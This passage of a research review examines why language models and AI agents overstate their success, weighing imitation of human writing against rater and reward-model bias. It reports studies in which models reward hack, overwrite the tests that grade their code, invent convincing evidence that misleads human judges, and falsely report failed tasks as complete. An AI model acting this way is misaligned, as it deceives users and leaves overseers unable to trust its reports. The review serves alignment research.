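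The evidence for the imitation explanation is mixed. The models changed the certainty of research findings more often in news versions than in paraphrases, and they changed the certainty of radiology sentences least often. This fits the prediction that overstatement varies with genre, because journalists often drop hedges while radiologists have established ways of expressing doubt. But when Belem and colleagues applied the same measure to news sentences written by people about the same findings, certainty had changed in only 23.9%, compared with 44% to 75% for the five models. Imitation of average human news writing therefore doesn't explain the models' higher rates, although the journalists may have had more context and different aims.

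Belem and colleagues also suggest that post-training may favour decisive answers, but their experiment can't show which training stage was responsible. Research on vocabulary offers a hint, as *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) reports that Juzek and Ward found no evidence that raw training data caused models to overuse words such as "delve".

Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 trials from public registry records instead of journal abstracts. These records contain the results but not the article's conclusion, and Williams told the models to use only the information in the records. One annotator scored 51 of the outputs on a scale where 3 means fully faithful. The outputs averaged 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims and 2.71 for balancing good and bad results. The second score is close to full marks, though Williams takes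 it as a sign that models favoured positive findings. The models added a good deal that wasn't in the record, but they didn't obviously choose material that made the treatment look better.

People's stated preferences don't explain every bold summary. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) asked scientists and laypeople how to report a significant, medium-sized effect. Among respondents, 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the second wording in 52% of its answers, while DeepSeek-V3.1 usually chose the first.

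ChatGPT-5's answers often differed from people's stated preferences, but it could still be imitating human writing, because scientists often use the unqualified form in their papers and models learn from those papers. ChatGPT-5's stated reasons also included the needs of non-experts, so it is again hard to tell simplification from overstatement.

### Papers written with a model's help

Researchers now use models to write papers as well as to summarise them. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compared abstracts from 44,946 papers at four machine-learning conferences before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Hedges fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, or from about one in every three abstracts to one in every four. Assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" stayed at about 9.3 per 1,000 words.

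Jang and colleagues argue that the decline in hedges fits models removing caution, because a change in research norms would have increased assertive language too. But hedges in *Science* were already becoming rarer before ChatGPT, and comparing two periods can't separate an older trend from the effect of a new tool. The subject matter of machine-learning papers also changed. Hedges fell at both conferences that Jang and colleagues checked separately, so a different mix of conferences doesn't explain the decline.

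An abstract might also contain fewer hedges because its results are stronger. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (Qiu, Chen and Li, 2025) allows for this by comparing abstracts based on the same research. It extracts the methods and results from 8,485 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. For each submission, a model then uses that material to write 30 new abstracts in the styles of different characters, including a sleep-deprived PhD student and famous AI researchers.

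GPT-4o judged whether the real abstract made stronger claims than each invented one. Qiu and colleagues used these judgements to calculate a score for every paper, with the same formula that turns raters' choices into reward scores. According to MIDAS's *Measuring AI Hype*, an account of a talk by Qiu, they had first tried asking a model to rate exaggeration directly, but most of its ratings were 2 or 3 out of 10. The comparisons worked better, and in a check on 69 pairs, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human judges 88.4% of the time.

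The rhetorical strength of abstracts declined slightly between 2018 and 2022, then rose sharply after 2023. Among papers from 2024 and 2025, models had written an estimated 20.9% of the text in the boldest tenth of abstracts and 9.0% in the most cautious tenth. The same estimates for earlier abstracts were close to zero at every level of boldness, so the method wasn't simply misclassifying bold writing as model-written.

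Qiu and colleagues conclude that writing tools caused most of the increase. The evidence for a link is good, but researchers who like bold claims may also be quicker to use a model. With two-thirds of the invented characters, the model wrote bolder abstracts than the human originals, which suggests that models tend to make claims bolder. That share depends partly on which characters Qiu and colleagues chose, though they also found it harder to get cautious abstracts from the model than bold ones.

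Editing experiments show more directly what models change. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked three models to revise student essays about self-driving cars. One student wrote that the benefits didn't outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, removed "perhaps" and wrote that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits, which reversed the student's reasoning.

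But models don't always make writing more assertive. In a separate experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, people who relied heavily on a model to write an essay were more likely to take a neutral position on whether money leads to happiness.

### Model-written text in later training data

If models make the claims in papers bolder and developers train new models on those papers, each generation of models could learn from bolder claims than the last. Some of the conditions for this already exist. Models help write papers, and training data such as Olmo 3's contains some chatbot text.

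Selection could strengthen the effect. *AI–AI bias* found that models choosing which of two papers to recommend for a literature review generally favoured the one with a model-written abstract. If the models that developers use to filter training data have the same preference, they might let through more model-written text. Bold papers may also reach more readers. Qiu and colleagues found that each extra point of rhetorical strength, on a scale from about −5 to 5, was associated with about 24 more citations after they accounted for reviewers' scores.

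Older writing would dilute the effect. Suppose models help write a fifth of new papers and remove half of the hedges from them. New papers as a whole then contain 10% fewer hedges. If new papers make up a quarter of the scientific text in the next corpus, hedges in that text fall by only 2.5%.

Nobody seems to have measured the whole loop, in which models rewrite text and a new model is trained on the results. Belem and colleagues tested part of it by having models paraphrase their own output five times. With research sentences, most of the change came in the first round. With radiology sentences, certainty kept rising, and the share that Claude Haiku 4.5 had made more certain grew from 20% to 40%. The experiment shows what happens when people repeatedly rewrite a text with a model, but it didn't test what a new model would learn from that text.

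Jang and colleagues found that some newer models reproduced the abstracts and contribution lists of recent papers better than older models did, and they suggest that the newer models had adapted to writing from after ChatGPT's release. Paper length could also help explain the difference, because recent papers were 48% longer and models with shorter context windows received less of their text. A model from the Qwen family had also written many of the contribution lists, which may have helped Qwen2, the newer model that matched them best. The scores measured similarity to the reference text, so even a real adaptation wouldn't show that the models had become less cautious.

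## Experiments that change the pretraining text

Researchers can test what a model picks up from human writing by changing the text it learns from, keeping the rest of its training the same and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Checking a finished agent's reports against its logs can't show what it learned from that writing. Several teams have changed the training text using documents about how AI systems behave. Nobody seems to have done it with human reports that overstate human work, which is the kind of text the imitation explanation is about.

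### How a base model could learn to overstate

In pretraining, a model scores best when its probabilities match the frequencies in its corpus. Suppose that a share q of some kind of report claims success, and that the model expects such a claim with probability p. Its average loss on this choice is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p = q. If 80% of the reports claim success, a model that expects the claim only 60% of the time will score worse than one that expects it 80% of the time, whether or not the claims are true.

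In a made-up example, 500 of 1,000 tasks succeed and 500 fail. People write up 450 of the successes but only 200 of the failures, and they describe 100 of those 200 as successes. Some of the reports show the output of a failing test.

| | Failing test shown | No failing test shown | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, reported as success | 9 | 441 | 450 |
| Failure, reported as success | 10 | 90 | 100 |
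| Failure, reported as failure | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 109 | 541 | 650 |
| Share that claims success | 17% | 98% | 85% |

People claim success in 50% of the failures they report and in 85% of all their reports. A model trained on these reports, with no other information about a piece of work, should therefore claim success 85% of the time, although only half of the work succeeded. Publication bias raises the rate from 50% to 69%, because 450 of the 650 reports are about work that succeeded, and spin raises it from 69% to 85%.

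An agent reporting on its own task has more information than that, because its log is in its context. If the log shows a failing test, a model that copied these reports would claim success 17% of the time. The figure is this low because the people in the example spun only 10 of the 100 failures where the test was visible. If they had spun 50, the model would claim success 54% of the time.

Imitation best explains overstated success in genres such as medical abstracts, where people sometimes claim success right next to the evidence of failure. A base model also has to infer which kind of text it is continuing, so it could write different reports from the same log under the headings "Press release" and "Bug report".

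Models can learn that some sources are more reliable than others. In one experiment in *Taken out of context* (2023), two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of chatbots, and the training data matched one outlet's descriptions more often than the other's. The model learned to repeat the more reliable outlet's descriptions. The task only required recalling a description, which is much easier than judging whether a report fits a log.

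A model might also learn to discount false statements when its corpus contains true ones as well. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this with small models and 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied these frequencies would assign equal probability to correct and wrong solutions.

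When the errors were random, the 86-million-parameter model assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solutions, so it favored them slightly. When the wrong solutions followed one false rule for each type of problem, the correct solutions got between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on the size of the model. Most of the shortfall from 50% came from the wrong solutions being slightly shorter, which makes a text more probable.

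Spin resembles the consistent errors more than the random ones. Researchers who miss their primary outcome tend to spin it in the same few ways, such as calling the result a trend or emphasizing a subgroup, and a model can learn when to expect this. But Krestnikov also found one consistent false rule that the models did partly discount, and couldn't explain why. Mathematical solutions are very different from prose, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it is for success reports.

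### Stories about good and bad AIs

In *Alignment Pretraining*, the largest public experiment of this kind, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave badly partly because they are trained on so much text about AIs behaving badly. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of longer or higher-quality documents. Many developers use this second phase, called midtraining.

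Tice and colleagues trained the baseline model on the ordinary text. For a filtered model, they used a list of blocked words to remove most writing about AI, about 9% of the corpus, and replaced it with other text. They trained two more models on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. Other language models had written these documents as research papers, news articles, film plots and so on. In each document, an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AIs chose well in one model's documents ("positive documents" below) and badly in the other's ("negative documents").

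The test had 4,174 questions, each with an acceptable option and a harmful one. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the new system faithful to the developers' goals, or make it appear faithful while being loyal to the AI's own values.

On the 2,671 questions that had matching documents, the baseline model chose the harmful option 45% of the time. The rate was 51% for the model with negative documents, 9% for the one with positive documents and 31% for the filtered model. On the questions without matching documents, the rate was 40% for both the baseline and the model with negative documents, 6% for the one with positive documents and 22% for the filtered model.

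The positive documents clearly had a large effect, which carried over to situations they hadn't covered. The evidence that negative documents make a model worse is much weaker. Guessing would give 50%, so neither the baseline nor the model trained on negative documents had much of a preference, and the difference between them disappeared on the new questions.

Tice and colleagues then post-trained all the models on the same example conversations and preference data. They also tested versions trained on the synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only in a short extra stage after it. The table gives results for the questions with matching documents. For the post-training column, they used a prompt that described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

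| Change to the text | Harmful choices before post-training | Harmful choices after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| Most text about AI removed | 30.9% | 27.7% |
| Negative documents throughout | 50.8% | 20.9% |
| Negative documents in midtraining only | 67.2% | 42.3% |
| Negative documents after midtraining only | 73.5% | 42.6% |
| Positive documents throughout | 9.2% | 9.3% |
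| Positive documents in midtraining only | 6.0% | 13.8% |
| Positive documents after midtraining only | 0.9% | 9.4% |

The positive documents still had a benefit after post-training. The baseline model chose the harmful option about 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with positive documents throughout.

The model trained on negative documents throughout ended up at 21%, well below the baseline, which is harder to explain. Tice and colleagues tentatively suggest that a model trained on a lot of text about bad behaviour represents that behaviour more distinctly, making it easier for post-training to suppress. Earlier research on toxic text found something similar.

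If that were the whole explanation, the models that read negative documents late should have benefited too, but they ended up worse than the baseline. They had read only about a tenth as many of the documents, so the effect may need more or earlier exposure. The safety examples used in post-training dealt mainly with toxic or dangerous requests from users, not with AIs deceiving people or seeking power, so it's unclear why they would have suppressed these choices in particular. Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each condition, so some of the difference could be ordinary variation between training runs.

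Human reports of work are spread through the whole corpus, so the models trained on the documents throughout training are the better comparison. In those models, the bad examples had little effect at first and seemed to have the opposite effect later. If overstated human reports worked the same way, they wouldn't explain much about finished agents. But developers often give scientific text and code extra weight in midtraining, and negative documents did more harm in midtraining than when they were spread throughout training.

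Tice and colleagues found that stories about virtuous AI characters had much less effect than the documents written to match the test questions. They tried two collections of these stories, including classic novels rewritten with a kind AI companion. They suggest that many of the tokens in stories go to plot and scenery, or that models of this size couldn't apply examples from everyday fiction to high-stakes choices. If models generalise this narrowly, the optimism of medical abstracts might have little influence on how an agent describes a failed code review.

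### Documents about gaming rewards

An earlier experiment is more closely related to success reports because it dealt with reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents about an imaginary version of Claude. In one set Claude often hacked its rewards, and in the other it never did. The documents discussed the behaviour but contained no examples of it.

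They continued training several base models on one set or the other, then tested the models on tasks that encouraged cutting corners. One task asked for a persuasive review of a phone based on its specifications. A review counted as reward hacking if it exaggerated the phone's features or played down reported problems. This resembles overstating one's own success, although the user had asked for a positive impression.

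For a base model from Anthropic's Haiku series, reward hacking rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after training on documents that described it as common, and fell to 2.9% after training instead on documents that said it never happened. For the largest model in a separate series, it rose from 4.7% to 9.1% with the first set of documents and fell to 3.5% with the second. These changes are substantial in relative terms but small in absolute terms, and they required a lot of text, about 150 million tokens for the first set and 92 million for the second. One of the other models didn't reward hack more after training on the first set.

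Realistic post-training removed most of the harm caused by the documents that described Claude gaming its rewards. The Haiku model trained on them had become more deceptive and had occasionally overwritten the tests that graded its code. These increases disappeared, except that deceptive reasoning remained slightly more common under one method (1.5% against 0.1%). Reward hacking also remained a little more common under every method, though some of those differences may be due to chance. The benefit of the other set of documents lasted through reinforcement learning but not through training on example conversations.

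Hu and colleagues also found that training text can have a delayed effect. After training on the documents and then on example conversations, their models almost never reasoned about how to get reward. When reinforcement learning in a simple environment then encouraged reward hacking, all the models did more of it, but those trained on documents about Claude gaming its rewards reasoned about reward much more often than the others. Similarly, human text might make an agent learn to falsely claim success more quickly once a grader rewards such claims, even if the agent seemed honest before.

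Documents that deny a behaviour can also teach it. Harry Mayne and colleagues call models' failure to learn negations in their training text "negation neglect". An informal project in 2026 applied the idea to reward hacking. One copy of a Qwen model was trained on documents that described ways to cheat on coding tests, and another was trained on the same documents with warnings at the start and end that the contents were false. Both copies learned about the cheats. In later reinforcement learning on flawed coding problems, both cheated more than a copy trained on neither set. However, they mostly cheated by writing the expected answers into their code, which the documents hadn't described.

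The project had only two reinforcement learning runs per group, with quite different results, so it is only weak evidence. If the effect is real, text that corrects overstatement could also teach it, because a retraction notice that quotes a false claim of success, or an article about misleading abstracts, still contains the claim.

Changing what a model says it believes may not change what it does. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to use documents to convince a model that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour, in the hope that learning to hack wouldn't make it behave badly in other ways. The model adopted the belief and maintained it under hostile questioning and debate, but learning to hack still led to wider bad behaviour. Telling the model during reinforcement learning that hacking was acceptable did much more to prevent that behaviour.

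### When later training pulls the other way

Tice and colleagues used fairly simple post-training without reinforcement learning, which plays a large part in training current agents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested their documents on a model similar in size to o4-mini, an older reasoning model. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of the positive documents, another on 230,000 of the negative ones, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason through mathematical, coding and other problems, partly by reinforcement learning. It left out safety training because that could have masked any effect of the documents.

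On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the three copies still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In realistic conversations, the copy trained on positive documents and the copy trained on negative ones behaved about equally well on most tests, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that any writing about AI safety may make the subject more prominent to a model, whether the AI described behaves well or badly.

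On agent tasks, average scores for the three copies didn't differ significantly. Judging by their names, Log Falsification and Long Document Verification are the tests most closely related to success reports. The copy trained on positive documents did best of the three on the first and worst on the second, so these results don't suggest a general improvement in honesty about work.

In other experiments, a very small amount of later training overrode the documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. One model trained on documents in which clerks followed a charter that divided the work by fixed rules, regardless of cost. It then trained on 8,192 example assignments in which the crew the charter required was also the cheapest. When the two conflicted in a later test, the model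 followed the charter 90% of the time.

Baines and colleagues then changed 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, to show the clerk choosing the cheaper crew over the one the charter required. After this training, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, even though it had been trained on 190 million tokens of documents about it. When asked, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

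The documents mattered more when later training didn't cover a point. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's rules out of the example assignments. GLM-4.5-Air applied those rules 53% of the time if it had been trained on the documents and 19% if it hadn't. The improvement was smaller when the documents only described the two rules without showing a clerk applying them. A smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, improved only from 26% to 37%.

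This suggests how human text could affect agents' reports even if post-training can easily override its influence. If post-training gives an agent no practice at some kind of reporting, as may be true of saying which files it didn't open, the agent might fall back on what it learned from human writing.

Some recent results are positive. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow improved behaviour in tests very different from the documents. Anthropic can choose its documents and post-training to work together, while the teams at OpenAI and elsewhere tested whether the documents' effects could survive training that didn't support them. Geodesic Research, the group behind the experiment by Tice and colleagues, accepts that changing pretraining text is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" once a model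 goes through commercial post-training.

### The missing evidence on human reports

These experiments show that pretraining text can change a model's behaviour, but they did not test the imitation explanation. Researchers trained the models on documents describing how AI systems behave, then told the models they were AIs or treated them as AIs during testing. To learn overstatement from trial abstracts, which are not about AI, a model would have to carry over a human habit into its role as an assistant.

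An overstated report is an example of overstatement, whereas Hu and colleagues' documents only described reward hacking. Baines and colleagues found that examples worked better than descriptions, so human reports might influence models more than the documents in some of these experiments did. But the examples in the Baines study showed an AI clerk doing the same job as the model in the test, which is a much closer match than a doctor's report on a melanoma drug.

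The nearest evidence from human text comes from models with extra training on science. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, compared such models with the general-purpose models they were built from. Each model wrote short paragraphs on 2,500 scientific and scholarly topics. A program rated how certain the wording sounded, from 1 to 6, and the researchers also recorded the probabilities the open models assigned to their own words.

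Overall, the scientific models sounded slightly more certain but assigned lower probabilities to their own words. For example, the 7-billion-parameter version of SciTulu scored 4.82 for certainty, while Tulu 2, the model it came from, scored 4.77. SciTulu's average token probability was about 80%, compared with 85% for Tulu 2. A model might show this pattern if it had learned the confident tone of scientific papers better than their contents.

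But the differences in tone were tiny, and the larger version of SciTulu gave its own words higher probabilities than its parent model did. The scientific models had also learned from different kinds of data and by different methods. Abu Ahmad and colleagues didn't vary how much of the text was overstated, so training on accurate papers might have had the same effect.

Others have proposed the imitation explanation, or something close to it, without testing it. In *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, Lee (2026) argues that models inherit the scientific literature's bias towards positive results. Lee suggests giving models the plans of 200 to 500 finished clinical trials and asking how likely each was to succeed. Too much optimism about the failed trials would fit the argument, but it would show only that models predict success too often. An agent with that bias might still report failure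 honestly once it sees the result.

Lee also proposes comparing medical fields. If models are most optimistic about the fields with the most publication bias, the literature would be a more likely cause of their optimism. The comparison wouldn't require training a new model, but fields differ in many other ways, including how much has been written about them.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) quotes the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who worked on problems posed by Paul Erdős with GPT-5 Pro and found models "overly confident in the power of existing methods". They weren't surprised, because mathematicians rarely publish explanations of why an obvious approach fails. This is a plausible guess about why models make overconfident plans, a problem that is related to false reports but different from them.

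Researchers could also trace an agent's false claims back to particular documents. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that searches the full training data of the Allen Institute's Olmo models for word-for-word matches with their answers. Nobody seems to have used it on success reports. If a model wrote "all tests pass", the tool could show whether the phrase appeared in pretraining documents, post-training examples or both. But a common phrase would match too many documents for anyone to identify a cause, and a match wouldn't show whether the original writer had been telling the truth.

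Smyth and colleagues suspect that post-training rewards caused the false claims they recorded, but they didn't test this either. An experiment that changed only the human reports in pretraining would help distinguish between the explanations.

### An experiment that would test the imitation explanation

Researchers could begin with several million records of human work, such as trial results, engineering logs and project histories, including many failures. For each failure, a language model would write two reports of about the same length and in the same style. One would describe the failure accurately, and the other would overstate the result in the ways people commonly do. None of the reports would mention AI.

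Researchers would then train one model on only the accurate reports, and others on mixtures in which a quarter, half or all of the failures had overstated reports. Each report would appear with its record, so the model could learn whether people admit failures that the record shows. To test publication bias separately, they would train another model on accurate reports but leave out most of the failures.

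The control would be the model whose extra documents were all accurate reports. A model trained without extra documents wouldn't be a good enough control, because any difference might come from training on more text about trials and engineering. This matters because, in OpenAI's results, documents about good and bad AIs had similar effects on many tests.

Researchers would also have to check that the reports were correctly labeled as overstated or accurate. *RIGOURATE* (2026) describes a model that compares a scientific claim with its evidence and scores it from 0 (well stated) to 1 (overstated). The model could check millions of reports, but people should also check a sample because trained coders often disagree about spin.

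Before post-training, researchers would first give each base model the log of a failed task under different headings, such as "Abstract", "Status report" and "Bug report", and have it write many reports. If base models copy the frequencies in their training text, the share of false claims should rise with the share of overstated reports in that text. In the invented example above, the model claimed success after a failing test 17% of the time when people presented a tenth of the visible failures as successes, and 54% of the time when they presented half of them that way.

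Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to one honest sentence and one overstated sentence is a poor way to measure how often it overstates success. Krestnikov shows that such comparisons can mislead when an error has many forms. Suppose a model assigns 50% probability to a single admission of failure and 5% to each of ten false claims of success. The admission is more likely than any one false claim, but half of the model's reports will be false.

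The second test would come after all the models had been through the same post-training. They would work as agents on tasks that a program could check, including some that were certain to fail. *MCAIR* (2026) sets out a suitable measure based on two yes-or-no judgements, whether the agent completed the task and whether its report says it did. The main result would be

overstatement rate = failed tasks reported as complete / all failed tasks

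Researchers should also count completed tasks that the agent reported as failed. Otherwise, a model that always admitted failure would get a perfect score.

This measure should count only failures that are visible in the log, since the others could be honest mistakes, and it should put omissions in a separate category.

A third test would add reinforcement learning. Half of the copies of each model would train with a grader given the whole log, and half with a grader given only the final message. If the copies trained with the second grader all came to overstate success equally often, regardless of their pretraining text, human text would explain little of the overstatement in finished agents. If the models pretrained on overstated reports made more false claims, or began making them earlier in training, human text would have contributed. The imitation explanation would have even stronger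 support if those models overstated more even when the grader had the whole log.

The first test would be affordable for a well-funded group. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models cost about $35,000 to train from start to finish. At that price, training three models on each of five mixtures would cost about $525,000, and the repeated runs would show how much results vary by chance. The later tests would need more capable models, because models the size of theirs can't manage long tasks with tools.

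Researchers could save money by adding the reports at the end of an existing large base model's pretraining. That might exaggerate the effect, since documents added late changed Tice and colleagues' base models the most. Finding no effect would also be hard to interpret, because every model's ordinary training text would already include many human reports, and the extra ones might be too few to change what the model had learned from them.

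## Preference data and models before and after it

According to the rater explanation, models overstate success because raters, who often can't check the work, prefer reports that sound confident. Training can turn even a slight preference for such reports into a strong habit.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

The formula given earlier, which turns the gap between two reward scores into the chance that a rater prefers one answer, is called the Bradley–Terry formula, after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It also works in reverse. If raters choose report A over report B with probability P, the reward model fits their choices best when

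r(A) − r(B) = log(P / (1 − P))

Suppose an agent has fixed four of the five bugs in a program. It writes one report claiming that the program now works, and another stating that four bugs are fixed and one remains. Raters who can't run the program choose the confident report 60% of the time. The reward model will learn to score that report higher by log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41 points.

A language model that matched the raters would write the confident report 60% of the time. But training rewards high scores, so it can push that share much higher. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the model's starting point. The best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies the odds of the confident report by e^(0.41/β). If the model originally wrote that report 30% of the time, the share rises to 39% when β is 1 and to 96% when β is 0.1, a common setting in direct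 preference optimisation. Real training may stop before reaching the best trade-off.

By the same arithmetic, training favours the candid report if raters check the work in more than one in six comparisons and always choose the candid report when they do. If they check a quarter of the comparisons, the confident report wins only 45% of the time, so it scores 0.2 points lower than the candid one. With β at 0.1, its share falls from 30% to about 5%.

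Some evidence suggests that preference training amplifies small biases in this way. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which a slight preference for longer answers grew much stronger during training. The paper also describes why such a bias is hard to remove. When researchers corrected for length, their reward models became less accurate overall and failed more than twice as often on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. Confidence may be similarly hard to correct for, since an agent that has finished the job has good reason to sound confident.

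### Confident answers and missed errors

Raters seem to trust confident answers too much. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions to sound authoritative or to sound cautious and uncertain. Paid online workers marked the errors in each answer. The researchers marked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate how many errors there really were.

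The workers missed many factual errors, especially when the answer was assertive. They reported more errors in the cautious answers than in answers written without any instruction about tone, although the researchers had found fewer in the cautious ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues compared the errors in 900 answers with overall ratings from a different group of workers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. This is a bad sign for honest reporting by agents, because saying that part of a task is unfinished looks more like a refusal than claiming success does.

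These results have limits. The researchers knew what they were looking for when they marked the errors. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, but better answers may simply sound more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained on a lot of preference data, was more assertive than other models at the same level of quality. That comparison is only suggestive, because the models came from different companies and differed in many other ways. All of the models are also now outdated.

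Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested directly whether training for approval makes errors harder to spot. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is preference training with a reward model. The researchers used two small, long-outdated models with about 7 billion parameters each. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs.

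The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments and once with one based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare models' answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Other people then judged the outputs, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. These judges earned more when they were right, which gave them a reason to look for mistakes.

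| Source of the reward | Increase in approval | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely changed. The question-answering model had fabricated evidence before this training too, but some of it was nonsensical. Afterwards it invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and contradicted itself less. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct outputs instead, the models became more accurate and misled the judges far less often. The flawed rewards therefore caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

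The experiment also allows a rough comparison between training by imitation and training for approval. The question-answering model first learned to imitate arguments from an earlier debate study, after which judges accepted its wrong answers 41% to 47% of the time. Reinforcement learning for approval then raised that rate by about 24 percentage points.

The programming result fits the grader explanation better than the rater explanation. Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they used simple tests instead, which they chose because their judges tended to check programs that way. The model learned to pass weak tests, and a preference for confident prose played no part in that. The models didn't report on what they had done in either task, so the study is indirect evidence about success reports.

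### Penalties for hedging

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared the answers that people chose and rejected in preference datasets, and found a bias against hedges. Words expressing certainty were slightly more common in the rejected answers, and plain answers beat emphatic ones slightly more often than they lost, so "raters prefer confidence" may not be quite the right description. Raters would presumably prefer "The fault is fixed" to either "The fault may be fixed" or "The fault is undoubtedly fixed". Agents' overstatements are often plain statements of this kind, such as "Done".

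Reward models have learned a similar bias. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that they tended to score an answer higher when it came with a high confidence rating. The problem persists in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five of them, including one that led a public ranking, on questions with known answers. The researchers began some of the answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

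All five reward models preferred a wrong answer without this opening hedge to a wrong answer with it. When the hedge came before the correct answer, their accuracy at choosing that answer over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. A language model trained with these reward models would learn to drop the hedge whether or not it knew the answer.

The penalty for hedging didn't seem to help the reward models recognise good answers. Fein and colleagues found and removed a pattern in each model's internal activity that tracked hedging. The penalty shrank, while average accuracy on a broad benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

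However, these studies tested doubt about facts, so they don't show how much raters or reward models penalise an agent for listing unfinished work. A rater could reasonably dislike a vague hedge like "I'm not entirely sure" but value a disclosure like "I read 74 of the 240 proofs", because the reader can act on it.

Some preference data rewards hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined VLFeedback, a set of answers about images that OpenAI's GPT-4V had rated. In pairs with answers of about equal length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. "Appears to" occurred 381 times in preferred answers and 206 times in rejected ones. The result shows that training on preferences doesn't always push a model towards confidence, though GPT-4V is an old model and caution may suit descriptions of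 images.

People's tastes vary widely too. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimated how much individual users cared about various features of an answer. Preferences about hedging varied so much that many users had the opposite preference from the average user. An estimated 16% gave no weight to accuracy, although that figure depends on the model's assumption that nobody prefers less accurate answers. A reward model trained on everyone's choices learns something like an average, so the choice of raters could make a model bolder or more careful.

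### The case of "delve"

Overused words are a useful comparison because counting them doesn't require judging whether a report is true. In medical abstracts on PubMed, "delves" rose from 0.21 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in early 2024. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that had become more common for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more often than human authors did. They looked for the cause in the training data, the design of the model and human feedback.

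The training data seemed an unlikely source. The words were much rarer in scientific abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's writing. Some commentators had suggested that "delve" came from the English of African raters, but Juzek and Ward found no regional variety in which the 21 words were especially common. This evidence is incomplete, since OpenAI hasn't published ChatGPT's training data. The samples of regional English also contained only about a million words each, which is very little text for measuring such rare words.

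A test of the model's design compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2 with the same architecture. Abstracts by people and by ChatGPT were about equally predictable to the base version, but ChatGPT's were more predictable to the chat version, which had been through post-training. This points to post-training, but the chat version could have been responding to something other than the 21 words.

Juzek and Ward's first test of human feedback was inconclusive. They showed 201 people in India pairs of abstracts, one of which contained the overused words. Participants had no significant preference overall, but they tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated the word with AI. They had also forced ChatGPT to include the words, sometimes where they didn't fit.

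A second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), gave clearer results. It compared the base and post-trained versions of the small model Llama 3.2 3B by having each continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts from 2020. The post-trained version used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often as the base version. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and all but one of them more often than the human authors had.

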